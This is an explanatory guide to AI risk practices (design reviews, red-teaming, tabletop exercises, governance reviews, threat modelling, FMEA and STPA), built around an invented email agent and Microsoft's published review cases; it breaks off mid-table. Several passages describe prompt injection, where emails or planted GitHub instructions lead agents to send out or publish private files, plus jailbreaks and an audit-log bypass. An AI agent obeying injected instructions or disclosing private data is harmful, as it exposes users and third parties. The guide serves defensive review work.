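# Red-team exercises, scenario simulations, design reviews and governance reviews for AI risk

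## The four practices and what each is for

Organisations that build AI systems, or buy and use them, rely on four recurring practices to find out what could go wrong and decide what to do about it: the joint design review, the red-team exercise, the scenario exercise and the governance review. In all four, people from different disciplines consider the same system and try to reach a shared judgement, but the group has a different question to answer in each.

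In a joint design review, people from several disciplines examine a planned system to identify what could go wrong while its design can still change. The review may take one meeting or several. A red-team exercise tests how the built system fails under pressure. For a limited time, people act as adversaries or difficult users and try to make the system fail. A finding is a failure they record, with its evidence, its severity and the name of someone responsible for it. A scenario exercise examines what the organisation around the system would do if something went wrong. Participants decide how to respond to an invented but plausible situation, and if they only talk it through, the exercise is called a tabletop exercise. In a governance review, people with authority over a release or a risk policy weigh the evidence, decide whether to proceed and record the decision.

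Suppose a software firm plans an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) that reads and sends email for a company's staff. At the joint design review, before any code is written, a security engineer points out that anyone can put text in front of the agent by emailing it. The group decides that the agent must ask its user before it sends an attachment outside the company. Once a working version exists, a red team spends two weeks emailing it while posing as suppliers, job applicants and angry customers, and discovers that it will forward a file without asking if the message looks like an internal IT notice. In the scenario exercise, participants imagine that it is Friday evening and the agent has sent one client's contract to forty others. Nobody in the room knows who is authorized to switch it off. The governance reviewers then consider the red team's finding, the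 fix and the lack of a written shutdown procedure. They allow a release to one department with outside sending disabled, over the written objection of the company's lawyer.

### Cross-disciplinary judgement

The lawyer's objection matters because these groups are meant to exercise cross-disciplinary judgement, which is a group's ability to reach a well-founded view of a risk that no single discipline in it could reach alone. If five specialists each submit a list of their own concerns, the group has not yet reached such a view.

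In the email agent's case, an engineer knows that a language model receives its user's instructions and the text of an incoming message in much the same form and can mistake one for the other. Security staff know that attackers will exploit this. A lawyer knows that some letters in the mailbox are legally privileged and that disclosing them can destroy the privilege. Someone from personnel, the domain expert here, knows that sick notes and grievances arrive in the same inbox. The people who write to the company never chose to deal with an agent, and they know what they would not have told a machine. It takes the combined knowledge of three of these people to recognise that one email from an outsider could make the company lose a lawsuit. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the work similarly: technical teams investigate the model's vulnerabilities, policy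 experts look for conflicts with regulation, ethicists look for conflicts of values, and domain specialists judge the effects in actual use.

Many failures may arise because specialists don't share what they know. Johnson (2013), in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, estimates that 80 to 95 per cent of failures in space systems ultimately come from human error or miscommunication, often because one person didn't know that a colleague had information needed for a decision. The figure is his impression after years in the field, not a statistic. It also includes slips such as a reversed sign in an equation, which a group of people from different specialties is not especially good at catching.

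Evidence from AI red-teaming also supports this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported efforts, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat and OpenAI's on GPT-4. Crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to focus on areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Subject-matter experts chose other risks and explored them in more detail, but they generally also had more time, and sometimes a version of the model without its safety guardrails. The six cases therefore can't show how much of the difference came from who the testers were and how much from the time and model access they had.

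Inviting experts from a discipline does not guarantee that they will speak up or influence decisions. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-team work in China and found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They also cite earlier research in which domain experts and field workers mostly collected data and had little say in design or decisions. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, describe software reviews in which organisers asked specialists in one part of a system to judge all of it, and reviewers who felt intimidated could avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet.

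The clearest sign that a session produced cross-disciplinary judgement, and not just attendance, is a hazard that only the mixed group found. This is easy to check if participants write their own lists before they meet, because any hazard that is on the joint list but on none of the individual ones came out of the discussion. Changed estimates are another sign, if people committed to a number or a ranking beforehand. Recorded disagreement is a third, so a unanimous record from a session that included both a product manager and a privacy lawyer is worth re-examining.

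A series of exercises by RAND, the American research institute, left traces of the last two kinds. The exercises, described in *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996), took senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries through an invented crisis with Iran six times between January and June 1995. According to the companion brief, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), participants took the threat far more seriously the more they learned and argued about it. They did not agree on how grave it was, and they were split between those willing to consider mixing domestic law enforcement with foreign intelligence and those strongly opposed. The shift in opinion is harder to interpret than the split, because several hours inside a fictional attack might alarm anyone, whether or not they have learned something true. Only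 the participants' stated reasons can show whether they changed their minds for good cause.

### Where the practices come from

Design reviews developed in aerospace. In the 1950s and 1960s, most of NASA's centres developed systems engineering, a discipline meant to ensure communication and design reviews across a project. Johnson reports that failure rates for robotic spacecraft fell from around 50 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent as the centres adopted it. Redundant parts and environmental testing were introduced in the same years, so reviews don't account for all of the improvement. Wernher von Braun's rocket team reached very high reliability without systems engineering, though it had three decades of failures to learn from.

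The American military wrote design reviews into a standard. *Preliminary and Critical Design Review Procedures and Effectiveness* (Bennett, 1987) explains that a preliminary design review compares the first design with the system's development specification, and a critical design review compares the detailed design with the draft product specification. A programme should enter its next phase only after the review has ended in approval. By 1982 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was complaining that most reviews gave more time to tutorials than to design problems. Bennett found a similar weakness when he surveyed Air Force programme managers and engineers, and he attributed it mainly to participants not knowing what a review should accomplish. Current defence guidance, DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, still includes both reviews as a way to assess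 a system's technical maturity and risks.

In software, Parnas and Weiss gave the review the narrower purpose of finding errors in a design and its documents before programmers turn them into code. Working on flight software for a Navy aircraft, they had designers spell out assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the specification, for instance that the system is always in at least one operating mode. People who cannot program can challenge an assumption once it is written out, and a mixed group depends on something like this.

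The governance review also has a precedent in aerospace. *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995) has the review board write up its findings and recommendations, the responsible manager state in writing what will be done about each, and a separate convening authority review and approve those responses. The board therefore never has to weigh a flaw against a launch date. The same separation is worth having in AI, where the people who find a problem often work for the people who want to release the system.

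Scenario exercises descend from war games. RAND's "The Day After..." series is the version most like today's tabletop exercises. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993, *"The Day After..." Study*) ran it to explore how Washington might respond to the spread of nuclear weapons. Small groups received a hypothetical nuclear crisis and had to write a decision memo to the president. The team had considered a questionnaire but dropped it, partly because the answers would have depended too much on the wording of the questions.

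Well before anyone applied the term "red team" to chatbots, it covered two jobs, questioning plans and attacking existing systems. This history matters for the dispute over the term. Feffer and colleagues date it to the US military of the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to play attackers against classified computer systems. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own plans.

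### Red-team exercise, benchmark, audit, penetration test

Three other kinds of check often sit next to a red-team exercise, and organisations sometimes report one under the name of another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For the email agent, it might be a thousand stock malicious messages and a count of how many succeed. Because the tasks stay the same, scores can be compared between versions of the agent or between rival products, but the benchmark misses anything its designers did not think of. A red team adapts each attempt to the agent's last reply, which makes it better at finding unexpected failures but worse at producing comparable numbers.

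An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard. For example, it might check whether a firm keeps an agent's logs for as long as its policy requires. People under audit have good reason to show that they comply, so Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from the older security literature that a red-team exercise "is not an audit", and that treating it as one tends to make people share less about possible weaknesses.

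The penetration test is the practice most similar to a red-team exercise. Hired experts try to break into a computer system, in this case perhaps by stealing the agent's password for the mail server. In computer security, Feffer and colleagues write, red-teaming starts from a model of the adversary and maps the weaknesses that such an adversary could use. The agent's red team might therefore pose as a supplier instead of breaking into the server, and correspond politely with the agent for three days until it sends them the customer list.

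In practice, these activities overlap. A red team may include a penetration test, or save its successful attacks as a benchmark for the next version. Readers of the results need to know which activity produced each claim.

### The dispute over what counts as red teaming

Red teaming has broad support, but there is much less agreement on what it is. In one survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat that laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", which is broad enough to include a benchmark run. Feffer and colleagues object that the order does not specify which risks the exercise should catch, who should take part, what resources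 they should have, or how to report the results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) starts from the broad sense of methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and notes that for generative AI the term increasingly also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses.

Majumdar and colleagues see this drift as a loss. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about plans, and AI companies have narrowed it to hunting for flaws in models they have already built. Yet AI failures can stem from decisions people made long before they wrote any code, and it is too late to question those decisions once the model is finished. They therefore want red teams to work at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, with model testing as one part of that work. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.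 For the email product, that might mean asking why the agent has to send anything, when one that only drafts replies would save most of the labour.

Others treat red teaming as a form of testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places it within the wider field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Its main aim there is coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of the harms a given model or system could produce, although the paper acknowledges that the practice still lacks a coherent theory. An older definition, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), falls between the two views. It describes a red team as attacking an organisation's "systems and practices", which includes people and procedures but still assumes there is something to attack.

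The critics' historical argument is the weaker half of their case. By their own account, security agencies were red teaming working systems in the 1980s, so testing built systems is hardly a recent distortion of the practice. Majumdar and colleagues also accept that AI red teaming is a subset of testing and evaluation, and at one point compare it to acceptance testing, which software teams carry out on a finished product. Their seven-stage scheme is an untested proposal, and they concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

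The practical half is much harder to answer. A red team can attack the email agent for a year without anyone asking whether the agent should be able to send mail, and by then the firm has spent money that makes "no" an unwelcome answer. Still, the two jobs don't need the same name. It is simpler to keep "red-team exercise" for adversarial attempts on something that exists, even a rough prototype, and to question plans and assumptions in the joint design review. The critics' complaint then applies to any organisation that offers its red-team results as its whole risk assessment.

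## Running a joint design review

A joint design review begins when some feature of a project triggers it. The project team then writes an impact assessment describing the system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned safeguards. Someone chooses the reviewers, the group meets, and its conditions are recorded in writing. Later events may reopen the case. Microsoft has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to trace most of these steps, although the company wrote all of the published accounts itself.

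Microsoft runs two overlapping kinds of review. Between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release and handled more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, the company's name for uses that could seriously affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights. The Sensitive Uses reviews are closer to a joint design review, because Microsoft tries to involve its experts early in development. More than 30 per cent of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, though a summary page in the same report applies that figure to the 2,500 releases.

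The number of cases is growing. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The latest total works out at about ten every working day, too many for any committee to discuss.

### What sends a project to review

Microsoft classes a project as a Sensitive Use if its foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict someone's human rights. Its examples are a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling.

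The trigger for review is much wider because it includes misuse. An email agent would go to review even if nobody designed it to affect anyone's job, because it reads sick notes and grievances, and a manager could ask it which team members complain most.

All of these criteria call for judgement, and the person who applies them first is usually on the project team and may not think of an inbox as an employment matter. Microsoft has moved part of the sorting to a small set of factual questions. Employees answer them, software sends the project to a matching set of requirements, and quality checks follow. "Does the system send messages to people outside the company?" is harder to get wrong than "Could it injure anyone?" But a factual questionnaire only catches risks that its writers foresaw, so it makes sense to sort projects this way and also let any employee refer a case. Microsoft's older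 training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a referral route that was open to sales staff as well as engineers.

A short list of restricted uses saves reviewers from debating the same cases repeatedly. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes Sensitive Uses from restricted uses, which the company's central Office of Responsible AI limits in advance, and from unsupported uses, which the system was not designed or tested for.

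The timing of the review is harder to settle. In its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for building AI, Microsoft (2022) told teams to complete an impact assessment while still defining the product, and to get their reviewers' approval before development started. Reviewing this early is attractive because changes take little work at that point. In a post from the same month, Microsoft wrote that the assessments had proved valuable for exploring harms "at the earliest design stages".

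Early reviewers, however, have only a description to judge, and they can't tell from it how often an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an email. The 2022 standard addressed this by splitting the work into stages. For human oversight, for example, teams defined their release criteria first and then tested a near-release version against them. Setting the criteria first also kept teams from quietly choosing ones that fit the results. Microsoft has since reworked the standard, so its current requirements may differ in detail.

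An organisation that buys its email agent is too late to influence most of the design, so its review has to concentrate on how staff will use the product. Microsoft now has separate rules for its own use of other companies' AI applications. Microsoft says its teams read the developer's documentation on intended uses, limitations and possible misuse, and check whether the application falls into a restricted category, which would bar them from deploying it. They then assess the risks of their own planned use and write down the risk that remains after safeguards and their reason for going ahead.

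### Writing the impact assessment

The template that Microsoft (2022) released alongside the standard would suit many smaller organisations with little change. For each intended use, the project team describes who will use the system, for what task and where. It also lists the people affected and the possible benefits and harms to each. The team then rates the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task, the unpredictability of the setting and the role people keep.

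The scale for the human role has five levels, from systems where people only troubleshoot when the system raises an alert to systems that do nothing until a person approves. The email agent could belong near both ends, since it might confirm meetings on its own but need approval to send a contract. That is a good reason to rate each intended use separately instead of giving the whole product an average rating.

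Failure and misuse have separate fields because they usually call for different safeguards. A clear preview may be enough for the user to catch a wrong file that the agent attached by accident, but the preview may look plausible if a stranger's email told the agent to attach the file. Microsoft has added threat modelling for agents, in which engineers set out who could cause harm and how. Microsoft's version covers misuse of tools, agents that gain extra permissions, false information planted in an agent's memory, and agents that interfere with one another.

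Either the project team or an outsider can write the assessment. The team knows the system best and will learn something by writing it. An outsider has less reason to play down a harm that could delay the launch, but may miss how the product really works. Microsoft has the team write the assessment and relies on reviewers to challenge it. In its guide to the template, Microsoft asks teams to work together on the intended uses, the people affected and the harms, and argues that fuller documentation makes it easier for reviewers to engage.

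Before development starts, the reviewers sign the assessment and confirm that people with different expertise contributed to it. The signatures are weak evidence of this, because they don't show whether anyone's view changed the document. The lists that participants write separately before they meet are a better check.

### Choosing the reviewers

An organisation can send designs to a central panel for review or put reviewers inside product teams. A central panel sees every difficult case, so it can treat similar projects alike and notice when several teams have the same problem. It also doesn't answer to the manager whose product is under review. But cases may queue, and the panel's members know each product only from what the team tells them. Reviewers inside the team hear about a risky feature informally, months before anyone fills in a form, but they have to keep working with the people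 whose projects they hold up, which can make it harder to object.

Microsoft uses both local and central review. Product groups have Responsible AI Champions, employees who help colleagues apply the rules, and harder cases go to a central Sensitive Uses team. Microsoft explains that in the older arrangement, the local champion gathered the facts and looked for guidance from similar past cases. The champion passed a case to a central working group if it had no precedent or needed more expertise. This division is sensible if someone occasionally checks a sample of the cases that champions did not pass on.

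The central team has members with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law. A further panel draws on Microsoft's specialists in human rights, social science, privacy and security. As Microsoft describes them, both groups consist entirely of its own employees. No radiologists or patients appear among the standing members, although many of the cases concern healthcare. They can still contribute as testers or research participants, but they may then have as little say in decisions as the domain experts in the research that Ren and colleagues cite.

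For a firm without a panel, five or six people are probably enough: the engineer who will build the system, someone from security, a lawyer, someone who does the work the system will take over, and someone to speak for people outside the firm. The product manager should be there to answer questions but should not chair the review.

### The meeting

Microsoft has published little about what happens during a joint design review. It recommends a group with varied backgrounds and a setting in which everyone is comfortable sharing a view, as most organisers would. The real case in that training module is more useful because it shows one of the main choices reviewers face: whether to judge a system as a whole or one use at a time.

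A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft to develop a face recognition system. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for review. The champion, the Office of Responsible AI and the account team assessed the risks with the agency and escalated each use to the central working group.

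The group decided each use separately. It would not support face recognition at traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. Identifying people in uncontrolled settings can lead to wrongful arrests, and Microsoft cites research in which AI was more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities. Microsoft explained the problem, and the agency dropped the plan for traffic stops. For the two prison uses, the group allowed a proof of concept with human control, a two-way feedback channel and staff training. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before extending the system to any other use.

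If the group had voted on the system as a whole, it would have had to refuse two uses that it found acceptable or allow one that it didn't. But splitting the decision is risky because approving a mild use can give an agency a dangerous capability. Once the agency has a working face recognition system, it needs less money and less persuasion to try it on the street. The requirement to come back was therefore important, though its effectiveness depends on whether Microsoft would find out if the agency ignored it.

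The group should spend its time on the points in dispute. The American defence reviews of the early 1980s turned into tutorials, and an AI review can easily do the same if half the members are seeing the system for the first time. Members should read the assessment beforehand, and the chair can give each of them a question they are qualified to answer. For example, the lawyer might have to explain which letters in the mailbox are privileged and what happens if one is leaked.

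### Conditions and who can enforce them

Few reviews end in a plain yes or no. Microsoft says its Sensitive Use reviews end in requirements, which often go beyond those that apply to every system. One reviewed feature, Smart Impression, drafts the concluding section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. To meet their requirements, the product team kept the feature off until a radiologist invokes it, and blocked drafts from entering the patient's record until the radiologist reviews and approves them.

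An engineer can test the second of these in an afternoon by trying to file a draft without approval, whereas "ensure appropriate human oversight" would have been untestable. Copilot Voice, the spoken version of Microsoft's assistant, has a similarly practical safeguard. The team worried that the system might mimic a real person's voice, so it built a mechanism that blocks speech too far from the set of voices on offer. A condition can also set a numerical limit. When Microsoft tested whether its Phi-4 model would infer personal traits from a speaker's voice, the model did so in 27 per cent of test prompts, and in 0.4 per cent once a system message instructed it not to. Reviewers could have required a rate below 1 per cent and tested whether the model met it.

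People who see too many approval prompts stop reading them. Microsoft's 2022 standard therefore required teams to test whether the people overseeing a system could do so effectively in realistic conditions, and to consider their tendency to rely too much on its output.

Reviewers' conclusions can be advisory or binding. If they are advisory, teams have less reason to hide problems and remain responsible for the product, but a team under pressure can ignore the advice. Making the conclusions binding guards against this, but every project then needs the reviewers' consent. Reviewers who will be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a good product may keep asking for more safeguards.

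In Microsoft's older process, the working group made recommendations, and senior leaders decided novel, high-impact cases. The 2022 standard required approvals before development. But if a system later missed its release criteria for human oversight, the team had to consult its reviewers and document a plan for managing the gap until it was closed. That wording seems to allow a release before the gap is closed.

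The aerospace procedure for unmanned missions, which requires written answers and a separate approving authority, is probably the better model for most organisations. Reviewers don't have to run the project, nobody can ignore them silently, and the person who accepts a risk has to sign for it. The procedure fails if the approving authority's bonus depends on the launch in the same way as the manager's.

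### Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

Microsoft has described two recent Sensitive Use reviews in some detail. Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails with attachments and scheduling meetings, so it closely resembles the email agent.

Microsoft reviewed Cowork because of its agentic capabilities. Such capabilities are not among the three published criteria for review, so Microsoft either applies those criteria broadly or has an unpublished one. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to identify the main risks, including harmful content, inaccurate work, jailbreaks, in which a user talks the model out of its restrictions, and cross-prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions contained in text from elsewhere, such as an incoming email.

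The product team then ran evaluations designed for Cowork and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only data that the user can access. It warns the user about suspected injections, labels its output as AI-assisted and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June, with a document for users on its capabilities and limits.

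These safeguards are sensible, but a reviewer of the email agent should examine two of them closely. Someone who tells the agent to "answer this morning's mail and attach whatever people need" has arguably given permission in advance, even for a file that an attacker requests. Microsoft does not explain how specific the permission must be. Limiting an agent to the user's own access also gives little protection when the user is a personnel officer whose mailbox is full of sick notes. Microsoft reports only that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance", without giving figures or a baseline.

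Copilot Health is a space within Microsoft's assistant where people can ask health questions and bring in medical records and wearable data. It had a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified the risks that answers might not rest on credible sources and that the system might answer without knowing enough about the person. In Microsoft's example of the second risk, a user mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. A doctor would want to know about the flight because the combination can point to a blood clot.

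To address the first risk, the team adopted a published National Academy of Medicine framework for judging health sources and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To address the second, it designed the system to ask follow-up questions. Clinical and safety experts helped design automated tests, and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated the product, as did members of the public. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States, to match the group from its user research.

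Other organisations could copy the condition that limits the first release to the kind of people who took part in the research. The list of risks is less satisfying, because both risks that Microsoft describes concern the quality of an answer. Microsoft presents them as examples, so the review may well have covered others. But a privacy lawyer would probably have started with the medical records, and a family doctor with the risk that a patient feels reassured and stays at home.

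### What the company leaves out

Both of these products launched. Microsoft chose which reviews to describe, and a company is unlikely to choose one that ended in bitter disagreement or a cancelled product. Microsoft's chapter on release decisions gives no figures for how many of the 450 cases the reviewers refused, how many projects they delayed and for how long, or how often they disagreed with each other or with the product team. The two case studies also omit the dates of the reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers saw a design that could still change or a product with a launch date.

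The face recognition case is a partial exception, since Microsoft describes a refusal and says it has at times advised its teams not to proceed with a project. But the module is undated and seems to describe an earlier arrangement.

Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A low one could mean that reviewers approve everything, or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them because of the published triggers. Anyone judging another organisation's reviews would learn more by first asking how many projects changed their design because of a review and how many conditions were still open at launch.

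### The record, and what reopens the review

An organisation can collect these figures about itself if it keeps proper records. Its main choice is whether to record the disagreements as well as the decision and its conditions. Company lawyers may prefer to leave the disagreements out, because an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain them, and some people speak more freely if nobody is writing down their names. But the next reviewers need to know which objections the group considered and why it rejected them, especially if they treat past cases as precedents, as Microsoft's champions did. A compromise is to record each objection with the discipline it came from, and to name only the people who made the decision or are responsible for a condition.

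The record should also list what would reopen the review. In 2022 Microsoft required teams to review each impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. These triggers work well for a product that changes only when its developers release a new version. An agent's risks can also change between releases, for example when it gains a tool or builds up a memory of its user.

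Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company's move towards more continuous governance, with monitoring of agents' actions and tests that engineers can repeat as a system changes. One incident that shows the need for this began when outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that administrators rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs from another system, found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the fault. Until the repair, any review that had counted the audit log as a safeguard was wrong, and on an annual schedule the reviewers might not have revisited it for months.

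With continuous review, there may be no day on which someone has to decide whether the system should keep running. A fixed review date forces that decision. It is safer to have both a fixed date and a list of events that reopen the case sooner. A change of the underlying model belongs on the list because the old test results may not hold for the new model, and Microsoft saw more teams make such upgrades in 2024. Any incident that contradicts an assumption in the record also belongs on the list.

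### A record for the email agent

The invented one-page record below is for the software firm's email agent and dates from before anyone wrote code. One of its conditions has no owner, which is a mistake real records often contain. Because of this, the firm can reach its Friday-evening scenario exercise without anyone knowing who may switch the agent off.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Email agent for staff mailboxes; review held 12 March, before coding |
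| Reason for review | The agent sends messages outside the company and reads mail that could affect people's jobs |
| Intended uses | Sort mail; draft replies; send replies and attachments for the user |
| Excluded uses | Evaluating staff from their mail; any use in the legal department's mailbox |
| People affected | Staff; clients, suppliers and job applicants, who did not choose to deal with an agent |
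| Present | Lead engineer, security engineer, company lawyer, personnel officer, product manager. Nobody spoke for people outside the company |
| Main hazards | An outsider's email contains instructions and the agent sends out a file; the file is a privileged letter and the company loses its protection in a lawsuit; the agent quotes a sick note to a colleague |
| Found only in discussion | The link between the outsider's email and the loss of privilege |
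| Condition 1 | The agent asks its user before it sends an attachment outside the company. Owner: lead engineer. Test: 200 scripted attempts, none of which gets a file out without a prompt |
| Condition 2 | The prompt shows the recipient's full address and the file name. Owner: product manager. Test: ten staff members try to spot a wrong recipient |
| Condition 3 | The agent has no access to the legal department's mailbox. Owner: security engineer. Test: attempted login |
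| Condition 4 | Someone has authority to switch the agent off and a written procedure for doing so. Owner: to be confirmed. Due before the pilot |
| Disagreement | The lawyer wanted an agent that only drafts, which would save most of the labour at much lower risk. The product manager wanted replies to go out overnight |
| Decision | Coding may start. All conditions are binding. The head of operations sided with the product manager on sending and accepts the remaining risk |
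| Reopen | Before release; on any new model, tool, mailbox or department; after any file goes to the wrong person; otherwise on 12 March next year |

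## Methods for finding hazards in a mixed group

A joint design review needs a method for finding the hazards it records. If the chair only asks what could go wrong, the engineer will mention bugs, the lawyer will mention lawsuits, and the list will depend on who spoke first. Four methods give the group a more definite place to start. In threat modelling, people start from an adversary. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from a part that fails. In system-theoretic process analysis, they look for commands that can do harm even if every part works, and in a premortem they start by imagining that a disaster has already happened. The software firm could use all four on its email agent before anyone writes code.

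### Threat modelling

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause harm, by what route, with what means and to whom. To build one, the group first draws the system, with boxes for the mailbox, the language model, the firm's files and the outside world, and arrows for the data moving between them. It then marks each place where data from people the firm doesn't control enters something the firm controls. The most important of these for the email agent is incoming mail.

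At each crossing, the group asks who might abuse it and how. Security engineers often use a checklist called STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Someone might suggest an email faked to look as if it came from the IT department as an example of spoofing, or a job applicant who gets the agent to open files applicants aren't allowed to see as an example of elevation of privilege.

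The group then writes each threat as a full sentence: "The other side in a lawsuit hides an instruction in an email to a personnel officer, the agent replies with a privileged letter, and the firm loses its protection in court." The security engineer can supply the route, the lead engineer the means and the lawyer the harm. If nobody can finish a sentence, someone has to find the missing information. Finally, the group decides where to block each route. In this case, it requires the user's approval before an attachment leaves the firm.

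*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading and publishing were each ordinary actions for the agent, so a group that considers one tool at a time could miss the danger of combining them.

In the main example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent resolves scheduling conflicts and emails the people affected. When a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. A group that only asked who might attack the calendar would probably not have foreseen this disclosure.

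### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method that examines a system part by part. For each part, the group lists the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure, its likely cause and any check that might catch it. Members then score each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the failure is hard to catch. In the traditional version, they multiply the three scores and work first on the failures with the largest products.

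| Failure of the email agent | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches a privileged letter to an outside reply | Firm loses its protection in a lawsuit | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Files a client's question in the wrong folder | Client waits days for an answer | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Signs replies with an old job title | Slight embarrassment | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |

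On these numbers, the firm should deal with the misfiled question first, and an old job title matters as much as a lost lawsuit.

The result is absurd because the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order, but the distances between them have no meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The ranking therefore depends on how the scale's designers happened to number the categories. If they had numbered the two worst categories 14 and 15 instead of 9 and 10, the order of severity would be the same, but the privileged letter would score 14 × 2 × 3 = 84 and rank above the misfiled question.

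Multiplication works with real quantities. Say a leaked letter would cost the firm £1 million, the agent would try to send one every ten years, and the checks would miss one attempt in five. The expected loss is £1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.2, or £20,000 a year. If the agent misfiles fifty questions a year, the checks miss three in ten, and each missed error costs £200, the expected loss is £3,000 a year. These figures are invented, and a firm with a new agent won't have real ones.

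Without such data, the group can keep the three scores without multiplying them. It sorts failures by severity first and assigns a safeguard and an owner to any failure with a severity of 8 or more, however rare it seems. Among failures of similar severity, the group compares occurrence and then detection. Occurrence scores are especially doubtful when an adversary is involved, because someone who discovers an email that works will send it again, and the score can quickly rise from 2 to 9.

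### System-theoretic process analysis

In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) make the more basic objection that FMEA analysts examine parts separately and assume that accidents come from parts failing. In one of their counterexamples, a Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The aircraft's software could substitute a missile in a better position, and because an antenna blocked the dummy, the software fired a live one. The pilot and the software had both done what they were supposed to do. INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, likewise assigns unreliable but safe systems to FMEA, and reliable but unsafe systems, such as the calendar agent, to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

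In the first of STPA's four steps, the group names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. In Doshi and colleagues' version of this step, which suits a mixed group, participants list everyone affected, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For example, a job applicant who writes to the firm values discretion, so one loss is that the applicant's current employer finds out. Nobody at the firm's March review spoke for people outside the company, and this exercise would have partly made up for that.

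In the second step, the group draws who controls what. A controller gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. As Thomas (2018) explains in *STPA intro*, it chooses its actions using a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. The email agent's diagram might look like this:

```
 Administrator                         User
   |  switch off,       ^ logs,          |  instructions,       ^ drafts,
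   |  set permissions   | alerts         |  permission to send  | previews
   v                    |                v                      |
 +--------------------------------------------------------------+
 |                         Email agent                          |
 +--------------------------------------------------------------+
              |  read, file,           ^  incoming mail,
              |  attach, send          |  error notices
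              v                        |
 +--------------------------------------------------------------+
 |                    Mailbox and file store                    |
 +--------------------------------------------------------------+
```

Even someone who can't program can see two problems. Nobody at the firm can say who the administrator is, and the agent may obey incoming mail as if it were an instruction from the user, when it should treat it as information.

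The third step is to go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*. The table applies them to the user's permission to send an attachment.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A command needed for safety is missing | The user is away and gives no permission, so a document misses a court deadline |
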